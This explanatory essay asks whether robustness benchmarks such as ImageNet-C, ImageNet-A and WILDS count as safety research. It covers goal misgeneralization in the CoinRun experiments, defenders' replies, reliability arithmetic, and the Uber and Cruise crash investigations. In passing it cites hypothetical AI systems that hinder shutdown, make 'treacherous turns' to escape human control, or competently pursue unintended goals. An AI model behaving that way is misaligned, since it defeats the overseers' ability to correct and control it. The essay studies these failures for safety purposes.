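# Are Capability Robustness Benchmarks Safety Research? The Replies to the Objective Robustness Critique

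## The critique that distribution-shift benchmarks test competence and not goals

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or conditions a machine-learning system encounters in training and those it encounters in use. For example, a model trained to spot tumours on tissue slides from a few hospitals faces a distribution shift when a different hospital installs it. Accuracy often falls, sometimes steeply, and over the past decade researchers have built standard test sets, or benchmarks, to measure by how much. Some researchers present this as safety work. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) offers its benchmark partly as a guide to which image classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the detection of unfamiliar inputs vital to such applications.

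Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, have an objection to the idea of robustness behind this work. A system that fails under shift may have become incompetent. It may also have stayed competent and gone after something its designers never wanted, and these researchers think that is the failure to worry about. (Defenders of robustness benchmarks have two main replies, one from the accidents that incompetence already causes and one from what any guarantee of aligned behaviour presupposes.)

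### What the benchmarks measure

Three of the best-known benchmarks test how well a model performs its task under shift. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C measures an image classifier's error rate on ordinary test photographs that software has degraded with noise, blur, weather effects or digital artefacts. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, which measures accuracy on 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because an existing classifier misclassified them. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) measures how much performance drops on ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, such as when data comes from a new hospital, a new wildlife camera or another part of the world.

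Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks instead measure whether a system can flag an input as unlike its training data. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which one dataset supplies the familiar inputs and others supply the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar inputs are either "near" (similar pictures of unseen classes) or "far" (such as handwritten digits for a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles). A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar input as more anomalous than a random familiar one.

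The scoring matters for the critique, so it is worth seeing one formula. For ImageNet-C, let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images a classifier gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. There are 15 corruptions and five severities. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions such as fog do not swamp easy ones such as brightness:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

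The main score is the average over the 15 corruptions, and lower is better. It is scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, and the newer ResNet-50 gets 76.7. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean photographs (24% against AlexNet's 44%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error before comparing, they found almost no change in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets.

ImageNet-A measures plain accuracy. Ordinary classifiers usually get 90% or more on normal images of its 200 classes, but the DenseNet-121 network gets about 2% on ImageNet-A's filtered images. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get roughly 90% on those images.

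WILDS gives the most careful account of what a shift is. Koh and colleagues treat all the data as a mixture of domains (a hospital, a camera, a country), each with its own distribution $P_d$. The training data follow $P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d$, and the test data follow the same sum with different weights $q_d^{\text{test}}$. Sometimes the test domains had zero weight in training, and sometimes only the proportions change. When only the proportions change, the usual score is performance on the domain where the model does worst. For example, a model that labels land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. Koh and colleagues included a dataset only if its shift caused a substantial drop in performance, and they left out others whose shifts did not. Performance therefore determines both a model's score and which datasets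 are in the benchmark.

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and WILDS all score a model by comparing its outputs with the answers its designers wanted and counting the misses, so the scores don't show why the model missed.

### Robustness on two axes

The objection goes back to *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note on an online forum. It wrote up an idea left over from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a longer report on "mesa-optimisers", which are trained models that themselves search for actions that score well by some objective. Training selects such a model for doing well on the designers' objective, so it should behave as intended in situations like those in training. Mikulik distinguishes two ways it can score badly in other situations. It may fail to generalise at all and break, or it may competently achieve an objective different from the intended one.

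Mikulik proposes picturing robustness as a position on two axes, something like "capabilities" and "alignment", rather than as one number. The first is now commonly called capability robustness, the degree to which a system stays competent under distribution shift. The second is called objective robustness, the degree to which it still pursues the intended goal under shift. A system that stays competent but no longer pursues the intended goal shows goal misgeneralization.

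If robustness of capabilities and robustness of goals are separate axes, more robust capabilities are good only to the extent that the system also keeps its intended goal in new situations. This is easy to miss when robustness is treated as a single quantity, because more of it then always seems better. Mikulik thinks that for some systems, people would rather the system be totally confused in a new situation than competently pursue the wrong objective.

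Mikulik matches the two failures to the distinction between benign and malign failures that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, drew in 2018. In a benign failure, the system performs poorly because it meets something new that it cannot handle. In a malign failure, it still behaves competently but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano was asking which failures one could hope to rule out even in the worst case, and he thought this might be possible for malign failures but probably not for benign ones. Later accounts tend to omit two of his caveats. He allowed that benign failures can be catastrophic when the stakes are high, just as human incompetence can, and he did not think the line between the two kinds was always clear.

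Robustness as a single number has an obvious measure, the difference between how well a system performs on the intended objective with familiar and with unfamiliar data. Mikulik concedes in *2-D Robustness* that the two axes have no obvious grounding in measurable quantities, and recommends the two-axis picture as an intuition. Readers pressed this point in the comments. One suggested measuring competence separately by inferring from the system's behaviour under shift what reward it seems to be maximising, training a fresh system to do equally well on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs. Another asked whether a pure capability failure exists. Someone had offered the example of an image classifier fooled by a doctored picture of a panda, and the questioner wanted to know why this was not a failure of the objective "classify pandas accurately".

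The best answer in that exchange concerned robots that plan by search. In a new environment, such a robot may do badly by its own explicitly written reward function simply because the search problem has become too hard. This looks like pure incompetence, but an observer who assumes the robot plans perfectly will infer the wrong reward function. So observers can't separate goals from competence by behaviour alone; they also need an assumption about how good the planner is. The same commenter thought this problem was less serious than it sounds, since people do tell incompetence from ill will in one another, and an experimenter can learn more by fine-tuning or prompting a model.

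Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, introduced the terms and tried to define them precisely. The definitions rely on the behavioural objective, which is what a system appears to be optimising. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even off the training distribution. It is objective robust if perfect pursuit of that objective would be in line with its training objective. It is robust, without qualification, if it performs well on the training objective even off the training distribution.

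Under these definitions, the benchmark scores measure unqualified robustness. ImageNet-C and WILDS compare behaviour with the designers' objective, not with whatever objective the model may have learned, so a failure of either capability or objective robustness lowers the score. The common shorthand that such benchmarks test competence and not goals is therefore a bit loose, since they test both and report one score. Not everyone in the field thinks the two need to be separated. A commentary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted under Hubinger's definitions, predicted that performance would rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model size, with no clear divide between the two kinds of robustness.

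### The agent that ran past the coin

For two years, no experiments supported the distinction. Koch, Langosco and colleagues then provided several in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The best known uses a video game called CoinRun. They published a revised version of the paper in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded for getting past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. With that much variety, the agent has to learn to handle levels in general rather than memorise sequences of moves.

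Koch and colleagues then put the trained agent into levels where the coin lay at a random, reachable spot. The agent mostly ignored the coin, and its reward was low. It sometimes bumped into the coin on its way, but often went past it to the right-hand end of the level, dodging the hazards as skilfully as before. They describe the agent as having a robust capability (getting through levels) and a non-robust objective, since "get to the end of the level" predicts its behaviour better than "go to the coin".

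One can object that the agent did nothing wrong. In training, it reached the coin whenever it reached the end, so nothing in its experience favoured one goal over the other. The researchers grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to single out the coin. They reply that this is the problem they mean to show, since rewards in complicated environments will usually have proxies that track them perfectly well until conditions change.

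The follow-up experiment is more informative than the original. The team trained further agents with the coin placed at random in 2, 3, 6 or 11% of training levels, then tested them all with the coin placed at random in every level. They scored an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as a failure of objective. Failures of objective became rarer as the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin rose. One reader of the published graph estimated that the first 2% reduced them threefold. The graph also drew comment because failures of capability apparently became slightly more frequent. A single average reward would have combined these two effects.

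Conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, show a different shift alongside the moved coin. When the contrast of what the agent saw was altered, its capabilities failed. Altered contrast is one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. The agent lost its reward under both shifts, but only the contrast change is the kind of shift that ImageNet-C includes.

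The researchers could distinguish pursuit of a wrong goal from simple failure, which Mikulik had no general method for doing, because they knew beforehand which wrong goal to look for and designed levels where pursuing it would look different from failing. When a system's wrong goal is unknown, there is no such behaviour to count. In the 2022 version, the team tried a more general method, which compares how probable a stretch of behaviour is if the policy is goal-directed with how probable it is if the policy is a "device", which maps observations to actions with no goal. Koch and colleagues tested this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, where they could list every possible goal in advance, and they concede that sorting all systems into agents and devices is somewhat restrictive. They also say that their game experiments show that such failures exist, but do not prove that they will occur in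 problems people care about.

### A better planner with a biased goal

CoinRun does not show whether greater competence can make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses an example about planning to argue that it can.

A system can plan with two learned models. A transition model $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ predicts which state follows from a state and action, and a reward model $p(r_t \mid s_t)$ predicts how good each state is. To act, the system uses the transition model to forecast the states that many different action sequences would lead to, adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, and picks a sequence with a high total.

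The effect of making the transition model's forecasts more reliable in unfamiliar conditions depends on the reward model. If the reward model is sound, the change is good, because the system makes fewer mistakes and more often reaches states that really are desirable. If the reward model has a systematic bias, the system more reliably reaches states that it wrongly rates highly, which it would often have missed before through bad planning. Ngo and colleagues conclude that measures which normally improve generalisation "may be ineffective or harmful" when the goal is wrong.

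Ngo and colleagues argue this from the structure of a planner and report no measurement for it. How much harm follows depends on how bad the overrated states are, which the example leaves unspecified. If the agent overrates reaching the right-hand wall, as in CoinRun, better planning gets it to the wall more often, and nobody is worse off than if it had fallen into a pit. The harm comes when the overrated states are ones the designers want to avoid. Many systems also have no separate reward model. Ngo and colleagues offer the planner as a source of intuition for those cases and say it is an open question whether such systems plan toward goals held implicitly inside a single network.

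### Three claims, and how far they reach benchmarks

The critics were mostly objecting to how people conceive of robustness, and applying their argument to benchmarks such as ImageNet-C or WILDS is an inference. Mikulik's note does not name a benchmark. Ngo and colleagues discuss interventions, not test sets. Koch and colleagues call existing work on robustness under shift largely complementary to theirs, and they made their demonstration by modifying Procgen, a suite of games that other researchers had built to test generalisation. The inference is a small one, because Mikulik wanted to replace a single number that compares performance off the training distribution with performance on it, and WILDS reports very nearly that. But the argument against the concept could be right and the benchmarks still be useful, and the critique combines three claims that need different evidence.

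The measurement claim is that nobody can tell from a benchmark score whether a system is incompetent or is competently pursuing a wrong goal. CoinRun supports this directly, because an agent that dies and an agent that runs past the coin both score nothing. An agent with the wrong goal would also presumably score well on new levels that kept the coin at the far right. The claim is weaker for image classifiers, and most of the benchmarks above are for models that classify or predict. A network that labels an image "cow" because it shows green pasture has learned the wrong cue, and whether we call that a wrong objective or a lack of skill makes no observable difference. Out-of-distribution detection also fits the claim awkwardly, since a warning that an input is unfamiliar could be useful whichever failure is coming. However, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*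 (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) finds that one common family of detectors mistakes a model's uncertainty for unfamiliarity in the input, and that a second family mistakes distance in the model's internal features for it.

The severity claim is that competent pursuit of a wrong goal is more dangerous than incompetence. Koch and colleagues argue for it by comparing worst cases. Incompetence can at worst cause an accident, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, whereas an agent with a wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Mikulik's example is a capable system that hinders attempts to shut it down. A commenter on his note predicted that capability failures will fade as models grow while alignment failures get worse. CoinRun is no evidence for any of this, because the two failures are equally bad in that game. The worst-case argument is also incomplete. An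 accident can be very large if the incompetent system controls something important, as Christiano had already acknowledged, and the harm a wrong goal can do is limited by the powers of the system that has it.

The backfire claim is that more capability robustness can make a system with a wrong goal more dangerous. If true, it would make robustness work a hazard rather than just a distraction, but it has the least support of the critique's claims. The support consists of Mikulik's remark about preferring confusion, the planning example, and the observation by Koch and colleagues that an agent must have learned fairly robust capabilities before its objective can fail in this way. The claim also applies only when the system's goal is already wrong and the method improves competence without changing the goal, as a better transition model does. Some robustness methods can change the goal too.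 Varying the training data is a standard way to make capabilities generalise, and in CoinRun, slightly more variety in the coin's position made the wrong goal rarer.

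## What defenders of robustness benchmarks have argued

Several texts defend robustness research, though most were not written to answer Mikulik or Koch and colleagues. One recurring argument, the accident reply, is that competence failures under shift cause harm, so measuring them is safety work. Another, the prerequisite reply, is that aligned behaviour cannot be guaranteed unless competence also holds under shift. Some defenders also argue that robustness problems draw in researchers who would not otherwise work on safety.

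### Distributional shift before the critique

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) lists robustness to distributional shift among five research problems about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer had a task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts the problems by what went wrong. In some, the designer wrote down the wrong objective, so even a perfect learner would do harm. In others, the designer knows the right objective, but evaluating it often is impractical. Distributional shift belongs to a third group, in which the formal objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but poor data or an overly simple model leads it to make bad decisions.

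Goal misgeneralization fits awkwardly here. The reward in CoinRun was correct, but an agent that has learned to run right could have a perfect belief about where the coin is and still run past it. Perfect beliefs would help only if "the coin is what earns the reward" counts as one of them and the agent acts on it. Amodei and colleagues were not dodging the issue, which Mikulik raised three years later. (One of them, Christiano, went on to draw the distinction between benign and malign failures that Mikulik used.)

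*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focuses mainly on failures under distribution shift that nobody notices. It reports first-hand observations of speech recognisers that were trained on clean recordings and did badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident. Its other examples are hypothetical. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor. An agent might overload a power grid because it wrongly perceives a shortage in one region. A safety check that relies on a learned vision system to confirm that a route is clear might also fail silently. This is an early form of the accident reply, which *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* restated in 2025, citing malfunctions in autonomous driving and errors in clinical systems.

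Amodei and colleagues say that a model trained on a distribution $p_0$ and used on a different one, $p^*$, should often perform well on $p^*$ and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and WILDS test performance on $p^*$. Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks test something close to the ability to detect bad performance, which does not require competence at the task. A system might correctly estimate that its error rate is high even when $p^*$ is too different from $p_0$ for accurate predictions.

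Amodei and colleagues do not think either is easy. One standard correction gives each training example $x$ the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. It works only if the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same, $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$. They call this assumption very strong and untestable, and they consider its untestability a particular problem for safety because a violation could go unnoticed. They also say that machine-learning systems come with a brittle implicit contract, under which good performance is assured only if the training and test distributions are identical. The prerequisite reply in effect extends this point to assurances about goals.

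The 2016 text also argues that it is more productive to discuss practical problems with existing methods than extreme scenarios about superintelligent agents, which could lead to needless speculation. The severity claim depends on comparing worst cases, so some of the later disagreement is about whether such comparisons are good evidence.

### Stop signs, the Flash Crash and competent errors

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 list. Two of its four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the earlier list. The new one has four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment, and the safety of the surroundings in which people use AI, such as computer security. Robustness covers deliberate attacks and rare events with extreme consequences, called "Black Swans".

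Defenders of robustness benchmarks use stop signs as an everyday example of why rare events matter. A sign may be tilted, partly hidden or shown on an LED panel. A car should sometimes ignore one, for instance when it is printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate or held upside down by a traffic officer. Each variant is uncommon, but misreading any of them can kill someone. Defenders also cite a real disaster, the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements, set off a feedback loop, and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

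The stop sign is a clear example for the accident reply, because a car that misreads a sign is incompetent by any definition, and the harm to victims is no smaller because incompetence caused it. The Flash Crash is a less clear example, because programs reacting to one another caused the damage, and it is hard to tell from the paper's account whether any single program was bad at its own task. A benchmark that scores one model at a time on fixed photographs would not reveal such a loop. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this, since they propose test environments in which a system's outputs change its surroundings and create feedback.

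They conclude that systems in settings dominated by rare events must be "unusually robust". They argue that more data will not be enough, because models trained on petabytes of driving data still fail on unusual road scenes. Matching human performance will not be enough either, since the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly groups of people cope with rare events. They ask for benchmarks with more extreme shifts than existing ones, including some that are hard even for humans.

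In the same passage they suggest that robustness work could move beyond classification and study "competent errors", in which an agent misgeneralises and carries out the wrong routine. Their example is a digital assistant that knows how to book flights with a credit card but picks the wrong destination. For this they cite the critics' own texts, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Risks from Learned Optimization*. This is the 2021 paper's most direct response to the critique, and it is a concession, because if competent errors call for new tests beyond classification, the existing benchmarks do not cover them.

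The concession is limited, though. Hendrycks and colleagues treat wrong-goal behaviour as one more kind of robustness failure that lacks a benchmark, whereas Mikulik wanted to stop treating robustness as one thing. Their example is also milder than Mikulik's, a system that hinders attempts to shut it down. They return to the subject under alignment, saying that the objective a system pursues in practice may differ from the one its designers wrote down. In their conclusion, they connect robustness and alignment by saying that even with aligned objectives, a Black Swan could cause a system to misgeneralise and pursue incorrect goals.

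An appendix to Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 paper rates each problem's importance from one to three dots, with three meaning that progress would directly reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent catastrophes. Robustness to Black Swans, or unusual events, gets two dots. Anomaly detection gets three, as do several problems about goals, including learning what people value and stopping systems from gaming imperfect measures of it.

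### The case put to alignment researchers

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* says little about existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explain that this was deliberate, because the paper was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of the subject. The stop signs and the Flash Crash were therefore examples for that audience, and may not be the authors' strongest argument.

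Hendrycks made a different case to alignment researchers in October 2021, in a comment for issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. Discussing Black Swans, he wrote that it is hard to be safe without high reliability, and that AI systems may become superhuman in important respects before they become reliable. Researchers regard MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as solved for typical inputs, but he noted that nobody yet had a classifier that was reliable on atypical ones.

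He also argues that if optimizing agents become unreliable in novel or extreme conditions, they "could start heavily optimizing the wrong thing", which would be an existential risk if the agents had enough power. He relates this danger to competent errors and to "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well until it can escape human control.

Hendrycks's argument challenges the critique's view that capability robustness and objective robustness are separate axes. In the planner that Ngo and colleagues describe, the reward model is learned, so it too can break down in unfamiliar states. If it does, a planner that had a good goal in familiar conditions will start pursuing a bad one, and objective robustness will have failed because a learned model did not generalise. Making the reward model more robust would then help preserve the goal, while improving the transition model would not.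 The argument thus supports robustness research on the parts of a system that represent its goal, but Hendrycks's comment offers no evidence on whether progress on ImageNet-C carries over to those parts.

The forum post states the prerequisite reply more bluntly, saying that "high reliability is necessary for safe superintelligence". In context, this refers to adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to cause errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, similarly says that the vulnerability of all contemporary systems to such attacks poses serious problems for existing alignment proposals. Distribution-shift benchmarks mostly test for accidents rather than attacks. Hendrycks links the two by describing robustness to unusual events as a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness.

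Much of the newsletter comment is about recruitment. Hendrycks wants more than a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety, and he thinks research only on artificial general intelligence will never attract that many. He argues that researchers not yet persuaded to address existing risks will be harder to interest in unfamiliar ones. He would rather win them over with interesting problems and prestige than with philosophical arguments. He expects a larger field to make safety methods cheaper and to accumulate many small improvements that a few specialists could not produce. He also tells the alignment community to stop sneering at people whose work is useful both now and later.

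This defence could succeed even if every claim in the critique were true, because it does not depend on what the benchmarks measure. For the same reason, it doesn't show that a robustness score measures anything about a system's goals. It also relies on a prediction that people who start by working on corrupted photographs will move on to other safety problems, or at least make the field more receptive to work on those problems. Hendrycks gives no figures for how often that happens.

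A year earlier, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020), who works on existential risk, had given out-of-distribution robustness 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, on a scale he calls entirely subjective. He thought the area would never be neglected, because companies need robust systems before they can sell products. Hendrycks and colleagues do not mention this argument in their discussion of Black Swans, but they have an answer to it, which is that companies have reason to make systems partly robust but much less reason to prepare them for events outside anyone's experience. If that is right, the case for safety researchers working on robustness is strongest for extreme shifts and weakest for the ordinary ones that a company's customers would complain about.

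### Risk as a product, and reliability in nines

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, gave these arguments a common framework, which they took from safety engineering:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

The hazard is the source of danger, including how severe and prevalent it is. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. A chemical plant can reduce the risk from leaks by using less dangerous chemicals, building far from towns, or giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the same three factors to AI research, where alignment makes the system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness lowers vulnerability.

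The framework treats robustness as part of safety without requiring it to address goals. The forum post makes this division explicit by defining robustness as protection against hazards from sources other than the model itself. Under that definition, wrong-goal behaviour belongs to alignment, although the 2021 paper had put competent errors under robustness. The critique's complaint that robustness benchmarks miss wrong-goal failures then amounts to saying that those failures are left to alignment research.

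But the equation is reassuring only if its factors can change independently. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it notional and say the multiplication sign only indicates that the factors interact. Suppose a method halves a system's vulnerability to unusual conditions but, because the system has a wrong goal, makes it two and a half times as hazardous. If we treat the factors as numbers, the risk rises by a quarter. The effect also depends on which system the method makes less vulnerable. A more robust monitor gives good protection against an agent with a wrong goal, but making the agent itself more robust may put everyone else in greater danger.

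The list of research problems that accompanies the framework drops Black Swans, the entry that most resembled distribution-shift benchmarks. Its only robustness entry is adversarial robustness, now with three dots. The accompanying text still includes unusual situations in its definition of robustness research, so the authors had not abandoned the idea. They may have dropped the entry because they wanted problems on which researchers could make progress without also advancing general capabilities.

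Hendrycks and Mazeika put the demand for reliability into numbers by counting nines. If a system succeeds with probability $p$, its number of nines is

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

so that 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Now let a system make a million decisions, and assume that each one fails independently with probability $10^{-k}$. The expected number of failures is $10^6 \times 10^{-k}$, and the chance of getting through without any is $(1-10^{-k})^{10^6}$.

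| Nines | Success rate per decision | Expected failures in a million | Chance of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 10,000 | about $10^{-4365}$ |
| 4 | 99.99% | 100 | about $4 \times 10^{-44}$ |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 | about 37% |

A score of 99%, or two nines, would be excellent on most of the benchmarks above, but over a million operations it means ten thousand failures. Even with six nines, at least one failure is more likely than not, and a 99% chance of no failures requires eight. Critch, despite his doubts about robustness research, makes nearly the same argument. He calculates that to be just 55% sure a million operations are all safe, one must be about 99.99994% sure of each, which is roughly 6.2 nines.

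Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that reliability can be good enough for ordinary risks but never for existential ones, since a single existential failure is permanent. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant average rate, one more nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) cuts the probability of failure tenfold and makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so each further nine is worth having.

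The arithmetic supports research on reliability better than it supports the existing benchmarks. The land-use model in WILDS has about 0.35 nines in the Americas and 0.17 in Africa. People have roughly one nine on ImageNet-A. A perfect score on all 7,500 of its photographs would show only, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such pictures is below about 1 in 2,500, or 3.4 nines. A benchmark of that size therefore can't show that a system is reliable enough for a million dangerous decisions, though it can show that a system is unreliable.

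If success means reaching the designers' goal, the number of nines counts failures from incompetence and from wrong goals together, just as a benchmark score does. A wrong goal also breaks the assumption that failures are independent, since the CoinRun agent tends to miss the coin in level after level once the coin has been moved.

### Which parts of the critique the replies reach

The accident reply bears on the severity claim. The Flash Crash shows how large an accident can be, which is a good answer to anyone who thinks incompetence is harmless. But it does not show that incompetence is as dangerous as competent pursuit of a wrong goal, and the defenders do not estimate the expected harm from each. If anything, their own importance ratings support the critics' view.

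Nobody in these texts disputes the critique's claim about what the benchmarks measure. The proposal to study competent errors accepts that existing benchmarks leave something out, and under the risk equation, wrong goals belong to a different branch of research. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may offer a way around the problem, since a system that stops and asks for help may avoid both failures of competence and failures caused by wrong goals. Amodei and colleagues had this idea before the critique existed, but they were thinking of failures of competence.

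With the prerequisite reply, defenders dispute an assumption behind the whole critique, that capabilities and goals can be made robust separately. If an agent's goal depends on learned components that fail under distribution shift, some robustness work also protects the goal. This partly answers the backfire claim, because in such cases greater robustness prevents a wrong goal from arising. The reply does not apply when the goal is wrong from the start, as it was in CoinRun.

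None of these replies answers the backfire claim for a system like that. Hendrycks and Mazeika come closest. They grant that more intelligent models could avoid failures more easily but also act more destructively, and they ask researchers to show that a method improves safety more than general capability gains would have. But that requirement concerns a method's effect on general capability, so a method could meet it and still make a system with a wrong goal better at reaching that goal in unfamiliar conditions.

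## Crash investigations: incompetence under unfamiliar conditions on the road

Self-driving cars are a good test of the accident reply because they encounter unusual situations on public roads and keep logs. The stop-sign examples that defenders cite are mostly hypothetical. When a real car hits someone, investigators can often see what its software detected, predicted and planned, so they can distinguish failures that a benchmark score would combine. The crash record is good evidence that failures of competence hurt people, but much weaker evidence that higher benchmark scores would have prevented the harm.

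### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

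| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
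| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Registers an emergency and holds off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The radar detected her when she was about 350 feet away, but the software failed to predict her path. It based each forecast on the object's earlier positions and a typical goal for that class of object. Whenever the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking steadily across the road. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay put, and it expected vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane to continue along the lane.

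Classifying her correctly might not have been enough. The software was not designed to expect a pedestrian away from a crosswalk to cross, although it could predict a crossing from someone's speed if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB is not quite consistent about why the software never consistently classified her as one. In one passage the agency blames the missing crosswalk and a design that ignored jaywalkers, and in another it says that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system.

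Uber had also capped the software's braking at 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity). If avoiding a crash required harder braking, the software waited one second before acting, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

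The recorded speeds imply that the SUV was about 22 metres from the woman when the one-second wait began. Stopping in that distance requires braking at about 0.86 g, which is above Uber's cap but below the 0.92 g that Tempe police found the SUV could average on that road. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just in time, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

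The operator could have prevented the crash too. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automated system. It added that Uber's inadequate safety culture had led it to assess risks poorly, supervise its operators badly and do too little about their tendency to become complacent. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, and the previous autumn it had cut the crew from two people to one. The NTSB also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while possibly impaired by drugs.

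This may not have been a case of distribution shift. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them to watch for jaywalkers. People pushing bicycles across the road at night may still have been rare in the training data, but the missing expectation about jaywalkers and the rule for discarding earlier positions were design decisions that more varied data would not have changed.

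A robustness benchmark might have caught part of the problem. ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion to ImageNet-C, measures how often a classifier changes its answer across nearly identical frames, and an unstable classification set off the forecasting failure here. But a test of labels would not have revealed that each change of label erased the object's history, or that the car would wait before braking.

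Two simulations suggest what would have helped. Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber had also changed the forecasting and braking by then, so the result does not isolate the effect of better recognition. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during self-driving tests. It avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensor performance, but the result suggests that an ordinary safety feature might have saved her without any improvement in Uber's perception software.

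### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to Smart Cities Dive, the taxi struck her at 18.6 mph and then moved towards the side of the road at up to 7.7 mph, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. The trade group IoT M2M Council, in *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, says Exponent found that the taxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the other car hit her. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reports that the taxi then failed to detect where the woman was after the impact, misjudged which part of the taxi had hit her, and got its own position wrong. It drove on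 when it should have made an emergency stop.

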